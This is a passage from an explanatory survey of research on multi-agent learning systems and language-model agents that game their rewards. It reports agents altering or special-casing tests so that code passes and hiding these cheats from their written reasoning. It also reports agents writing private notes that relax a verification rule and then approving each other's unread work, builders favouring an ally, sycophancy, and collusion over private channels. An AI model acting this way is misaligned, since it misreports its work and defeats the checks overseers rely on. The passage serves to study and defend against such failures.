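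The workers' rewards, like the sellers', were correct. But the planner was learning at the same time, so it could adjust its tax rates to what the workers did. Compared with standard tax schedules, it set a higher top rate and gave larger net subsidies to people with low incomes. A higher top rate reduces the gain from bunching income into one year, although the planner was rewarded for welfare and had no separate incentive to stop tax avoidance. The workers still gamed the system, but the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, which included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

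*The AI Economist* (2021), a later paper on the same system, tested the planner in a simple economy where theory gives the best tax, and the planner found it. In a more complex world with four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The survey adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure, and that the workers could respond only in ways the simulation allowed. Real taxpayers can respond in many more ways. In the 2020 experiments with human participants, the planner's advantage was smaller. Its taxes roughly matched the Saez formula on equality and productivity and did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

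### Self-interest that produced ordinary trade

Self-interested learners do not always learn to profit at others' expense. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built Fruit Market, a world where agents pick apples and bananas, walk around to find partners, and exchange fruit. Each agent is good at producing one fruit and prefers to eat the other, so both sides can gain from a swap.

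The agents learned to trade without built-in knowledge of economics. When the researchers changed how many apple and banana trees grew, prices and quantities moved as textbook supply and demand curves predict.

Unlike in the pricing experiments, the buyers here were also learners. Each exchange affected both agents' rewards, and either agent could learn to refuse a bad offer. The number of traders may also have mattered, since adding sellers weakened collusion among the Q-learners.

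When apples and bananas grew in different areas, each area developed its own prices, and some agents began to buy fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. They profited from a price gap, much as the workers profited from a gap in the tax schedule, but they did so by taking fruit to places where it was scarce.

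## Agents that set or judge each other's rewards

In the market experiments, the formulas for demand and profit stayed the same whatever the sellers learned. In other systems, one agent's output determines another's reward. An agent may build the tasks that another trains on, score its answers or approve its work. This saves people from writing thousands of tasks or reading thousands of answers, but agents can learn to exploit the judge. If the judge's own reward rises when the other agent does well, the two may also learn to cooperate.

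Human judges can be fooled too. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips of a robot hand, shown from only one angle, and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A judge that is itself a learning agent might, unlike these people, gain something from approving a bad grasp.

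### Paying a level builder for the gap between two players

An agent trained in a narrow range of environments often fails in unfamiliar ones. A designer can have another agent build varied training environments, but must then decide what to reward the builder for. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) showed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a builder rewarded whenever the learner fails makes mazes with unreachable goals. Placing the walls at random avoids this but rarely produces anything like a maze.

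Their method, PAIRED, adds a second player, which is the builder's ally. Both players attempt the same level, and the builder and its ally are each rewarded with

regret = U(ally) − U(learner)

where U is a player's total reward on that level. The learner receives the negative of this amount. An impossible level earns the builder nothing because both players fail, and a trivial one earns nothing because both succeed. The builder profits only from levels that its ally can solve and the learner cannot yet solve as well.

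If faster solutions get higher rewards, the builder also has a reason not to make levels too hard. Suppose solving a maze gives a reward of 1 point minus 0.01 for each step. If the learner fails, the builder gets 0.8 for a maze that the ally solves in 20 steps, but only 0.3 for one that takes the ally 70 steps. The builder does best with the easiest maze that the learner can't solve, so it has to build harder ones as the learner improves.

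Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes. In one labyrinth, learners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners whose builder was rewarded for their failures and 0% for learners trained on random layouts.

The method relies on the builder and its ally working well together. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the two jointly make the best possible response to the learner, the learner minimizes its worst-case regret at equilibrium. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the ally stops improving, the builder can no longer teach the learner anything once the learner matches the ally.

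### When the builder can treat the players differently

The builder and its ally can also cooperate in a way that defeats the method's purpose. Dharna and colleagues report that the PAIRED researchers tried the method on a simulated robot learning to move. The builder could change the resistance of a joint while a player was moving, instead of fixing the level in advance, and training failed. The builder appeared to apply much stronger forces to the learner and to make the task easier for its ally.

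This raised the builder's reward because that reward is the regret, which is the ally's score minus the learner's. Suppose that under equal conditions the ally scores 0.9 and the learner 0.6, so the builder's reward is 0.3. If the builder removes all resistance for the ally and stops the learner from moving, the ally scores 1, the learner scores 0, and the builder's reward rises to 1. The regret is then as large as possible, but it measures only the unequal treatment. The learner gets no useful practice, since nothing it does can succeed.

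The researchers did not determine how the builder told the players apart. Once the two players had learned to move differently, the builder may have identified them from the robot's position and movement. The ally might even have learned to return to positions that the builder could recognise.

Training can succeed even when the builder acts during play. In a test by Dennis and colleagues, the builder applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step. PAIRED kept the task solvable, and its learners coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction than learners whose builder was rewarded for their failures. It is unclear why the other attempt failed. In the maze experiments, the builder could not change the maze during play because it had to finish each maze before either player entered.

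### Language models that write problems for each other

A language model can act as the builder by writing problems for another model, or for a copy of itself, to solve. This creates more to exploit than a maze does, because somebody also has to decide which answer is correct. The incentives predict a different kind of useless problem for each way of rewarding the problem setter:

| What the setter is rewarded for | Useless problem that pays well | Possible check |
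|---|---|---|
| The solver's answer differs from the setter's | A problem with a wrong answer key | Get the answer from a source neither model controls |
| The solver succeeds about half the time | A question that amounts to guessing a coin toss | Require the answer to follow from the problem |
| Several attempts disagree, with the majority answer counted as correct | An ambiguous question | Verify the majority answer independently |

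Suppose the setter's reward is 4p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of success. The reward peaks at 1 when p is one half. If a genuine problem starts there, the reward falls to 0.36 once the solver succeeds 90% of the time, so the setter has to keep finding new problems. If the setter instead asks the solver to predict a coin toss, the reward stays at 1 because the solver cannot get better at it.

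One of the stronger checks is to use problems that ask for a program's output, because running the program gives an answer that neither model can alter. Running it several times can also reveal random output. A problem that passes may still teach nothing, since a setter could write programs that are merely tedious to follow. This reasoning is based only on the reward rules, so it does not establish how often a trained setter would discover such problems.

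### Two agents that approve each other's work

In the next arrangement, each agent is both worker and judge. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied a game devised by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. Two copies of a language model play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent:

1. solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, while a log records its use of software tools;
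2. exchanges five rounds of messages with its partner;
3. accepts or rejects its partner's work;
4. learns its reward and whether each verdict matched the facts, then writes a private note for later episodes.

The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, with nothing omitted or summarised. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and each message can hold only 200. Five messages carry about 1,000 characters, so the complete log never arrives and the rule requires both agents to reject.

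An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether its partner's answer is right, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's own answer. It is instructed to maximise its total reward while following the rule. The agent gets truthful feedback on whether its partner's answer was correct, but not on whether it checked that answer. An agent that obeys the rule by rejecting a correct answer is therefore told that its verdict was wrong.

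According to Luo and colleagues, the original study tested ten models, and pairs came to approve each other's unread work in 93.6% of runs. On a subset of ten task sequences, both agents approved unread work in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B and in 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Better models were not reliably more careful. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks on those sequences, but its pairs still approved unread work in 82% of episodes.

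Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on the same sequences. No agent approved unread work in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In the original study's runs with this model, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it next time in 63.8% of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. These figures are only correlations. Fish and colleagues replaced their pricing agents' plans to test their effect, but nobody replaced these notes to see whether the verdicts changed.

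### Why approval pays

Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p, and the agent has no log. For its own verdict, the agent earns an average of 10p points if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects, so accepting earns more whenever p is greater than one half. In this game p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned about 1.3.

Each accurate verdict also earns the partner 10 points. If both agents always accept, each expects 17.4 points per episode, and if both always reject, each expects 2.6. Luo and colleagues call the result collusion, but it needs no agreement or threat of punishment, because accepting is the better choice for each agent whatever its partner does. This harms whoever relies on the check, since about one in seven of the approvals given without reading the work let through incorrect work.

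A designer might try to correct this by adding a penalty for accepting incorrect work. Let an accurate verdict earn 1 and an inaccurate one −1, with an extra penalty λ if the agent accepted work that was wrong. Without the log, the expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting pays more when 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), so the penalty has to exceed

λ* = (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

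At p = 0.87 this is 1.48/0.13, or about 11. It rises steeply as the agents become more capable:

| Share of the partner's work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty that works at first can therefore stop working as the agents improve, as the StarCraft teams' victory bonus could. Very large penalties cause a different problem, because rare mistakes then dominate the training signal.

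Changing the incentive may also fail to stop agents that have already learned to approve unread work. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested such agents by telling some that rewards had stopped and others that a new agent had replaced their partner. Luo and colleagues report that both groups kept accepting unverified work. The Q-learning sellers' prices fell when they met new partners, but an agent that has concluded that the log is unnecessary can apply that conclusion to any partner.

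### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, also called PROVE, rewards a verdict according to whether the agent had the evidence for it:

| | Accurate verdict | Inaccurate verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | +1 | −1 |
| No complete log, agent rejects | 0 | 0 |
| No complete log, agent accepts | −1 | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting scores 1 point more than accepting, however reliable the partner is. But an agent that obtains the log and judges correctly earns 1 point, so rejecting everything is not the best policy. A simple program, rather than either agent, decides whether the log arrived. It splits the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear verbatim in the partner's messages.

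The agents still see the game's original points and feedback during training. The new reward affects only how training changes the model. PROVE also assigns it separately to each kind of action:

| Action | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The reward for that verdict |
| Message | The average reward for both agents' verdicts |
| Private note | The reward for the agent's next verdict |
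| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if its answer is correct, otherwise −1 |

Giving each run a single score would be less effective. Suppose an agent plays the same sequence of episodes four times and approves unread work once, twice, once and once, for totals of −1, −2, −1 and −1. The average is −1.25, so a method that scores whole runs would reinforce every action in the three runs that scored −1, including the unread approvals. PROVE instead compares each verdict with the same agent's verdicts in the same episode of the other runs. An approval counts against the agent in any episode where it rejected the work in another run.

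Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games, some of which allowed messages long enough to carry the log. They then tested it on ten new task sequences, each run for the full ten episodes. When the log could not be delivered, the share of episodes in which both agents approved fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The model solved 86.5% of its own tasks, compared with 87.0% before.

The reward for task work helped preserve the ability to solve tasks. After four of the twelve training updates, a version trained without this reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. This version also more often approved work without reading it.

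After training, the agents still received misleading feedback. When they rejected work without the log, the feedback marked them wrong in 86% of cases, compared with 91% before training. But they wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these episodes, down from 78%, and rarely acted on such notes. A trained agent also rarely approved unread work when paired with an untrained one, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for its partner.

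### What the test leaves open

A model could reach a low rate of unread approvals by learning to reject everything. The games in which the log could be sent provide a check for this. In those games, the trained model accepted in 92.3% of cases once the complete log had arrived, almost the same rate as before training.

In these games, the trained agents still sometimes approved without the complete log. Some partners sent the whole log with small formatting changes, which the strict check did not recognise. Even under a looser check that compared only letters and digits, 21% of the trained agents' verdicts were approvals without the complete log, down from 35%. The fall to 1.0% therefore applies to the case where the log could never arrive and an episode counted only if both agents broke the rule.

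The trained model also followed a reworded version of the rule and handled message limits of 100 and 400 characters. But all the tests used one game, one model and two agents at a time. The ten models in the original study had no training in this game, so the comparison with them shows the benefit of that training but does not rank the models by general honesty.

The method needs a rule that a program can check, such as accepting code only after its tests pass. It does not cover cases where the evidence is hard to judge. The agents must also be unable to alter the program's record of the evidence, or they could fake it. Even so, the game measures a failure close to what Zhang lists as verifier collusion.

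### Training an auditor against a hacker

Designers can also give the judge a goal that conflicts with that of the agent it judges. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new ones. The language model may learn to exploit that network's mistakes, for example by writing longer answers because the network tends to score them highly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find such mistakes and another to detect when the first had found one.

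The hacker is a language model that earns

R + λ log A

where R is the reward model's score for an answer and A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. If A is 0.9, the second term is only −0.11λ, but if A is 0.1 it is −2.3λ. The hacker therefore looks for answers that score highly without arousing suspicion. A further penalty stops it from drifting into text unlike ordinary language.

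The auditor examines the reward model's internal activity as well as its final score. It learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers by the hacker. A high-scoring answer may simply be good, so the researchers identified suspicious ones by looking for answers that scored above the one people preferred but produced internal activity that differed from the usual pattern for better answers. They also kept some of the hacker's old answers in the auditor's training, for the same reason that self-play systems keep past opponents.

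Once this contest ends, the researchers freeze the auditor and use it to train a new language model with the reward

R × A^γ

where γ sets how severely suspicion reduces the reward. Among high-scoring answers in one test, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small open models in the study. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and cheating on code means using tricks such as altering the tests instead of solving the problem.

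| Training | Sycophancy | Average summary length | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers helped, but adding the auditor worked better. With the auditor, the model was no less useful. It solved 38.4% of coding problems on the first attempt, slightly more than the 37.1% it solved with the reward model alone. However, it still cheated on code almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

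The attacks transferred between tasks more readily than some of the defences. After a hacker was trained only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was not directly rewarded for sycophancy. Auditors trained on sycophancy could also detect padding, and those trained on padding could detect sycophancy. But both were only slightly better than chance at detecting cheating on code, so a designer may need examples of each broad type of exploit.

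Because the frozen auditor is now part of the reward, a model in training could learn to exploit it too. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor can withstand this because it was trained against a hacker that was trying to evade it. But in the Go experiments, KataGo still lost to a newly trained attacker after similar training. Training a new hacker against the frozen auditor would be a comparable test. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which outside developers may not have.

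### A conjecture about agents that reward by helping

An agent might influence another's reward without formally judging it. *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) suggests that agents that meet during training could help others whose behaviour they favour and hinder those whose behaviour they dislike. Training reinforces what successful agents did, so the favoured behaviour would become more common.

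Unlike LOLA agents, which steer others' learning to raise their own reward, these agents would try to spread a behaviour whether or not it raised their reward. Khoriaty and Riché argue that the agents might lose little reward by doing so, in which case training would do little to discourage it. How much they lost would depend on how the designer set up the rewards. Khoriaty and Riché describe the idea as conceptual and speculative.

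## How cheating spreads among language-model agents

Agents can also spread a behaviour unintentionally by copying whatever worked for others. Language-model agents that write software often read one another's code, plans and notes, so a cheat that one agent learned in training may reach agents that nobody trained to cheat. Programming tasks are well suited to studying this because researchers can check separately whether a program passes its tests and whether it solves the problem.

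### Training a model to cheat

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta first trained four small open models to cheat. They began by training each model on almost 50,000 invented documents about software testing, which described and condemned several ways of passing a test without solving the task. After some ordinary instruction training, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on 1,461 hard programming problems. The model earned most of its reward when its program passed a test that these cheats could fool.

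A second, strict test, which had no effect on the reward, ran each program directly and compared its answers with the correct ones. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained one of the known cheats, passed the leaky test and failed the strict one. They checked by hand 400 of the programs they had counted as cheats, and all were cheats.

All four models learned to cheat, although their instructions during this practice never mentioned cheating. Two of them hid almost every cheat in their written reasoning, and the other two hid about 30% of theirs.

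### What other models copied

Hu and colleagues used two of these models as sources, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and one on Gemma-3-12B. The two sources favoured different cheats. Fourteen clean models, which had not gone through this training, then each saw 3, 5 or 10 programs from a source. The prompt introduced the programs as the team's earlier solutions to other tasks and said that they had passed the automated grader. The clean model then had one attempt at a new problem. The table shows how often eight of the models cheated:

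| Clean model | 3 programs from the Qwen source | 10 programs from the Qwen source | 10 programs from the Gemma source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
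| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The other six models cheated in at most about 1% of attempts. The Qwen source's cheat probably spread more easily because it looked like ordinary supporting code, whereas the Gemma source's cheat had no apparent connection to the problem.

A model that rarely copies a cheat may be unwilling to copy it or may lack the skill. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the Qwen source's cheat from code. But when the same source wrote a plan in plain language for it to carry out, Llama cheated on 16% of problems with one attempt, and on 41% when it could try again with revised plans. It never cheated with a clean planner. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger programmer, so lack of skill probably isn't the reason for its low rate. After seeing ten of the Qwen source's programs, it still cheated on 25% of the problems where it failed its first attempt and could keep revising.

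Sources trained only on the documents or only with reinforcement learning spread almost no cheating. No clean model cheated in more than 2.1% of attempts after seeing their work. These sources rarely passed even the leaky test, so the researchers had to give them extra attempts to collect enough programs.

In another control, Hu and colleagues instructed an ordinary copy of Gemma to cheat and to encourage others to do the same. It cheated about as often as the trained source, and its cheats spread about as well. The clean models were evidently responding to the code they saw, regardless of whether its author had been trained or instructed to cheat.

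### Chains of agents

A cheat would soon disappear if only its first author could pass it on. To test whether other agents also pass cheats on, Hu and colleagues arranged clean agents in chains of six. The first agent saw programs from a trained source, and each later agent saw only programs that passed from the agent before it.

On the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. The researchers then restricted each chain to problems that its model, working honestly, solved in at most half of its attempts. Under this restriction, cheating persisted in several chains, and it increased in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the Gemma source. Along these chains, code comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive.

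Programs from the sixth agent led models to cheat far more often than the original Gemma programs did. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 83% of attempts after seeing ten programs from the sixth agent, compared with 15% after seeing ten from Gemma. For Qwen3-235B, the rates were 87% and 16%.

A theorem in the same paper gives the condition for a rare cheat to grow. Let x be the share of cheats among the passing programs that an agent hands on, and let k be the number of programs that the next agent sees. Let θ be the probability that this agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k, and u the probability that it passes without cheating when it has seen none. If x is small, about kx of the next agent's attempts follow a look at one cheat, so about kxθ of its attempts are cheats, while about u of them pass without cheating. The new share of cheats is therefore about

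x′ ≈ (kθ/u) x

The factor R = kθ/u works like the reproduction number of a disease. A rare cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

Suppose an agent sees five programs and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. On easy problems, where it passes honestly in 80% of attempts, R is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so a 4% share of cheats falls to about 2.5% at the next agent. On hard problems, where it passes honestly in 25% of attempts, R is 2 and the share roughly doubles. The agent copies cheats at the same rate in both cases, but on hard problems it produces fewer honest programs, so cheats make up a larger share.

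The theorem assumes that agents never invent the cheat themselves and that θ and u stay the same along the chain. It also covers only rare cheats, so a cheat with R below 1 might still spread if it started out common. In the growing Gemini chains, θ did change, because the excuses in the code got better. Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for cheats that came with a justification and below 1 for cheats without one.

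The researchers then tested the effect of dilution by adding extra honest solutions to the pool from which each agent's examples came. The formula predicted that cheating would stop growing when these extra solutions made up about 53% of all candidate programs. Cheating grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results support the formula well, but they come from one model and one kind of cheat.

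Cheating agents can also gain influence without other agents copying them. In another experiment, a manager model assigned each problem to one of four coders after seeing their past work and how often it had passed the leaky test. Several manager models chose the cheating coder more often than they chose a version of it that didn't cheat.

### Reviewing the code

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review on coders that followed plans from the Qwen source. In the first, each coder had to reread its program and check whether the program really solved the problem. All the coders then cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

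In the second, a separate model accepted or rejected each program. Most cheats were rejected. When the coders received the reviewer's comments and could try again, several reviewers accepted almost no cheats. Most reviewers were more likely to accept a cheat when told that the program had passed its tests, so the leaky test could mislead the reviewer as well as the coder.

Even the reviewers that caught nearly every cheat also rejected some genuine solutions. Both kinds of error affect how cheating spreads. If a reviewer accepts a share a of the cheats and a share b of the other passing programs, R is multiplied by a/b. With R at 3.4, a reviewer that accepts 25% of cheats and 95% of the rest lowers it to about 0.9, so a rare cheat dies out. A reviewer that rejects half of everything leaves R unchanged, because it removes cheats and honest examples in equal proportion.

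These reviewers had no stake in the outcome, unlike the agents that earned rewards for approving each other's unread work.

### One accepted cheat in a shared record

Hu and colleagues' clean models could have solved their problems honestly, and their instructions did not forbid the cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied problems that agents could not pass honestly. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

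In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their submissions. In the first round, 33% of these agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. They cheated because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they were in teams with an empty record and did not see the sentence. Nobody planted the first cheats, but they did not come from the agents' interaction.

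In the later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents in these live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, and a problem that tempted one agent may also have tempted its teammates. To isolate the effect of seeing a cheat, Vaid planted cheats in otherwise identical records. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

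Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from cheating. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record (34%) cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations, which could both be true. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the effect of the labels and of the sentence about acceptance. They may also learn how to cheat from the record, since it shows working code for a test that no correct program can pass. That would explain why agents copied cheats marked as rejected. The second explanation suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record, which Vaid leaves to future work.

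Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

### New tasks and larger networks

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% did so, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Most of the effect evidently depended on continuing the conversation, which still contained the earlier cheat.

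Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings kept that share at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

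The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this. At most six of the 191 agents free to choose were its neighbours, or about 3%, well short of the first 11%. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Agents may therefore cheat because they see honest work fail, as well as because they see cheating succeed. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules.

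### Differences between models and settings

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most, while GPT-5.5 copied almost nothing. The difference between the two Claude models may come from the newer one's training, but their instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to give up, and Hu and colleagues' clean models had neither. These results do not support a general ranking of companies' models.

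A teammate's words had much less effect than its code. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three and gave them similar unsolvable problems. Each team also had a scripted fourth member. Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases when it stayed silent in the team chat, 66.2% when it said it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said it had reported the faulty test.

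The averages combine models with very different cheating rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 98% of cases after the confession, 45% after the honest message and 78% after silence. The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and 86% of its agents had written the cheat before the fourth member could post anything, too early for that member's message to influence them.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on the project 200 times. Claude Code did not copy or remove the cheat in any run. This was an informal test of one product, but it suggests that a cheat can remain in shared code until a more susceptible agent reads it.

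### Plans to collude that came to little

Collusion is harder than copying because several agents have to agree on a plan and carry it out, while copying needs only one agent to act. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would collude if given the opportunity. Teams of agents divided up software tasks, aiming to get the most done for the group at the lowest cost. The researchers gave two randomly chosen members a private channel without suggesting a use for it. They repeated this with 19 models.

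The researchers measured messages and actions separately. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, they calculated how much more reward each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, then checked whether this amount was smaller for the pair than for their teammates.

With the private channel, the collusion rating rose by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage over the others rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the effect could easily be zero. The paper also reports that the advantage increased in 58% of the models (11 of 19), but chance alone would produce an increase in about half.

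The agents' messages were often mild. In one example, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and suggested that the pair avoid duplicating work. The experiment also gave the pair more room to communicate, so its results cannot distinguish the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

The clearest sign of action came from GPT-4.1 mini, which Nakamura and colleagues ran 50 times instead of 10. Its pairs gained an advantage of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory.

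When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 of the 19 models. Some pairs still planned to collude and then made choices that did not benefit them. Two agents running Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose first, although better choices were available.

Observers who rely on what agents write can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the agents cheat. Nakamura and colleagues' agents discussed more collusion than they carried out, whereas the models Hu and colleagues trained often cheated without mentioning it.

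### From copying to learning

After the original sources were trained, no agent in these experiments updated its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The clean models copied the cheats they saw, much as they would follow any other worked example. The hide-and-seek players and pricing algorithms, by contrast, changed their policies as they learned from one another. Researchers also arranged most of the first cheats. Vaid planted them in most experiments, and Hu and colleagues gave their models documents describing the cheats before the reinforcement learning began. The results show how readily a cheat can spread once it exists, but provide little evidence of how often one would arise in ordinary use.

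Copying could matter more if the agents were still learning. As with Tran and Yu's price wars, training cannot reinforce a cheat that an agent never tries. Suppose a model on its own would try a certain cheat once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 training attempts, it would have about a 10% chance of trying the cheat even once. If it instead reads a teammate's cheat and copies it in 20% of attempts, it will soon earn the reward many times, and training may make it use the cheat even without an example to copy.

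*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training one model on many tasks with an imperfect checker. Cheating increased more when the same cheat worked on more of the tasks, and giving each task its own copy of the model removed this effect. Agents that share one network, as the hide-and-seek players did, could therefore pass on a cheat through their shared weights as well as by reading each other's work.

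An experiment could test whether agents that copy cheats from each other also learn to cheat on their own. Researchers would train several agents that do not yet cheat, each with its own weights, on problems with a test that can be cheated. One group would read its teammates' passing programs during training. A second would read only programs that had also passed a strict test, and agents in a third would train alone. The researchers would then give every agent new problems, without access to other agents' programs, and use the strict test to count cheats. If the first group cheated most, its members would have learned the cheat from each other and kept it.

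Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, one agent would learn while its teammates stayed frozen, which would show whether learning together adds anything to copying from a fixed cheater. In the second, the agents would share one set of weights. The researchers would need to repeat each version many times and apply the strict test throughout training, since the pass rate alone would not reveal cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that a model's pass rate and the share of its passes that are cheats can rise together.

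## Observations outside designed experiments: petrol prices and a frontier training run

In working systems, unlike in most of those coding experiments, observers can see what agents do when nobody has deliberately introduced the behaviour. Real money or real computers are also at stake. But observers cannot rerun a market without its pricing software, so they have no control group and must estimate what would have happened without it. They also depend on whatever records exist.

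Two cases have unusually detailed records. One is the German petrol market, where many stations began using pricing software in 2017. The other is a group of OpenAI's language-model agents that began cooperating in 2026, although OpenAI intended each to work alone.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for signs that pricing software had weakened competition in a real market, as it had in simulated ones. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change as it happens, and drivers can see the prices through apps and websites. The researchers had prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

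Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain in a 2023 summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that the developers reveal little about how the software works. According to its promotional material, it trains on past prices, sales and costs, then keeps adjusting as new results arrive. The developers also say that most customers let it run without human intervention.

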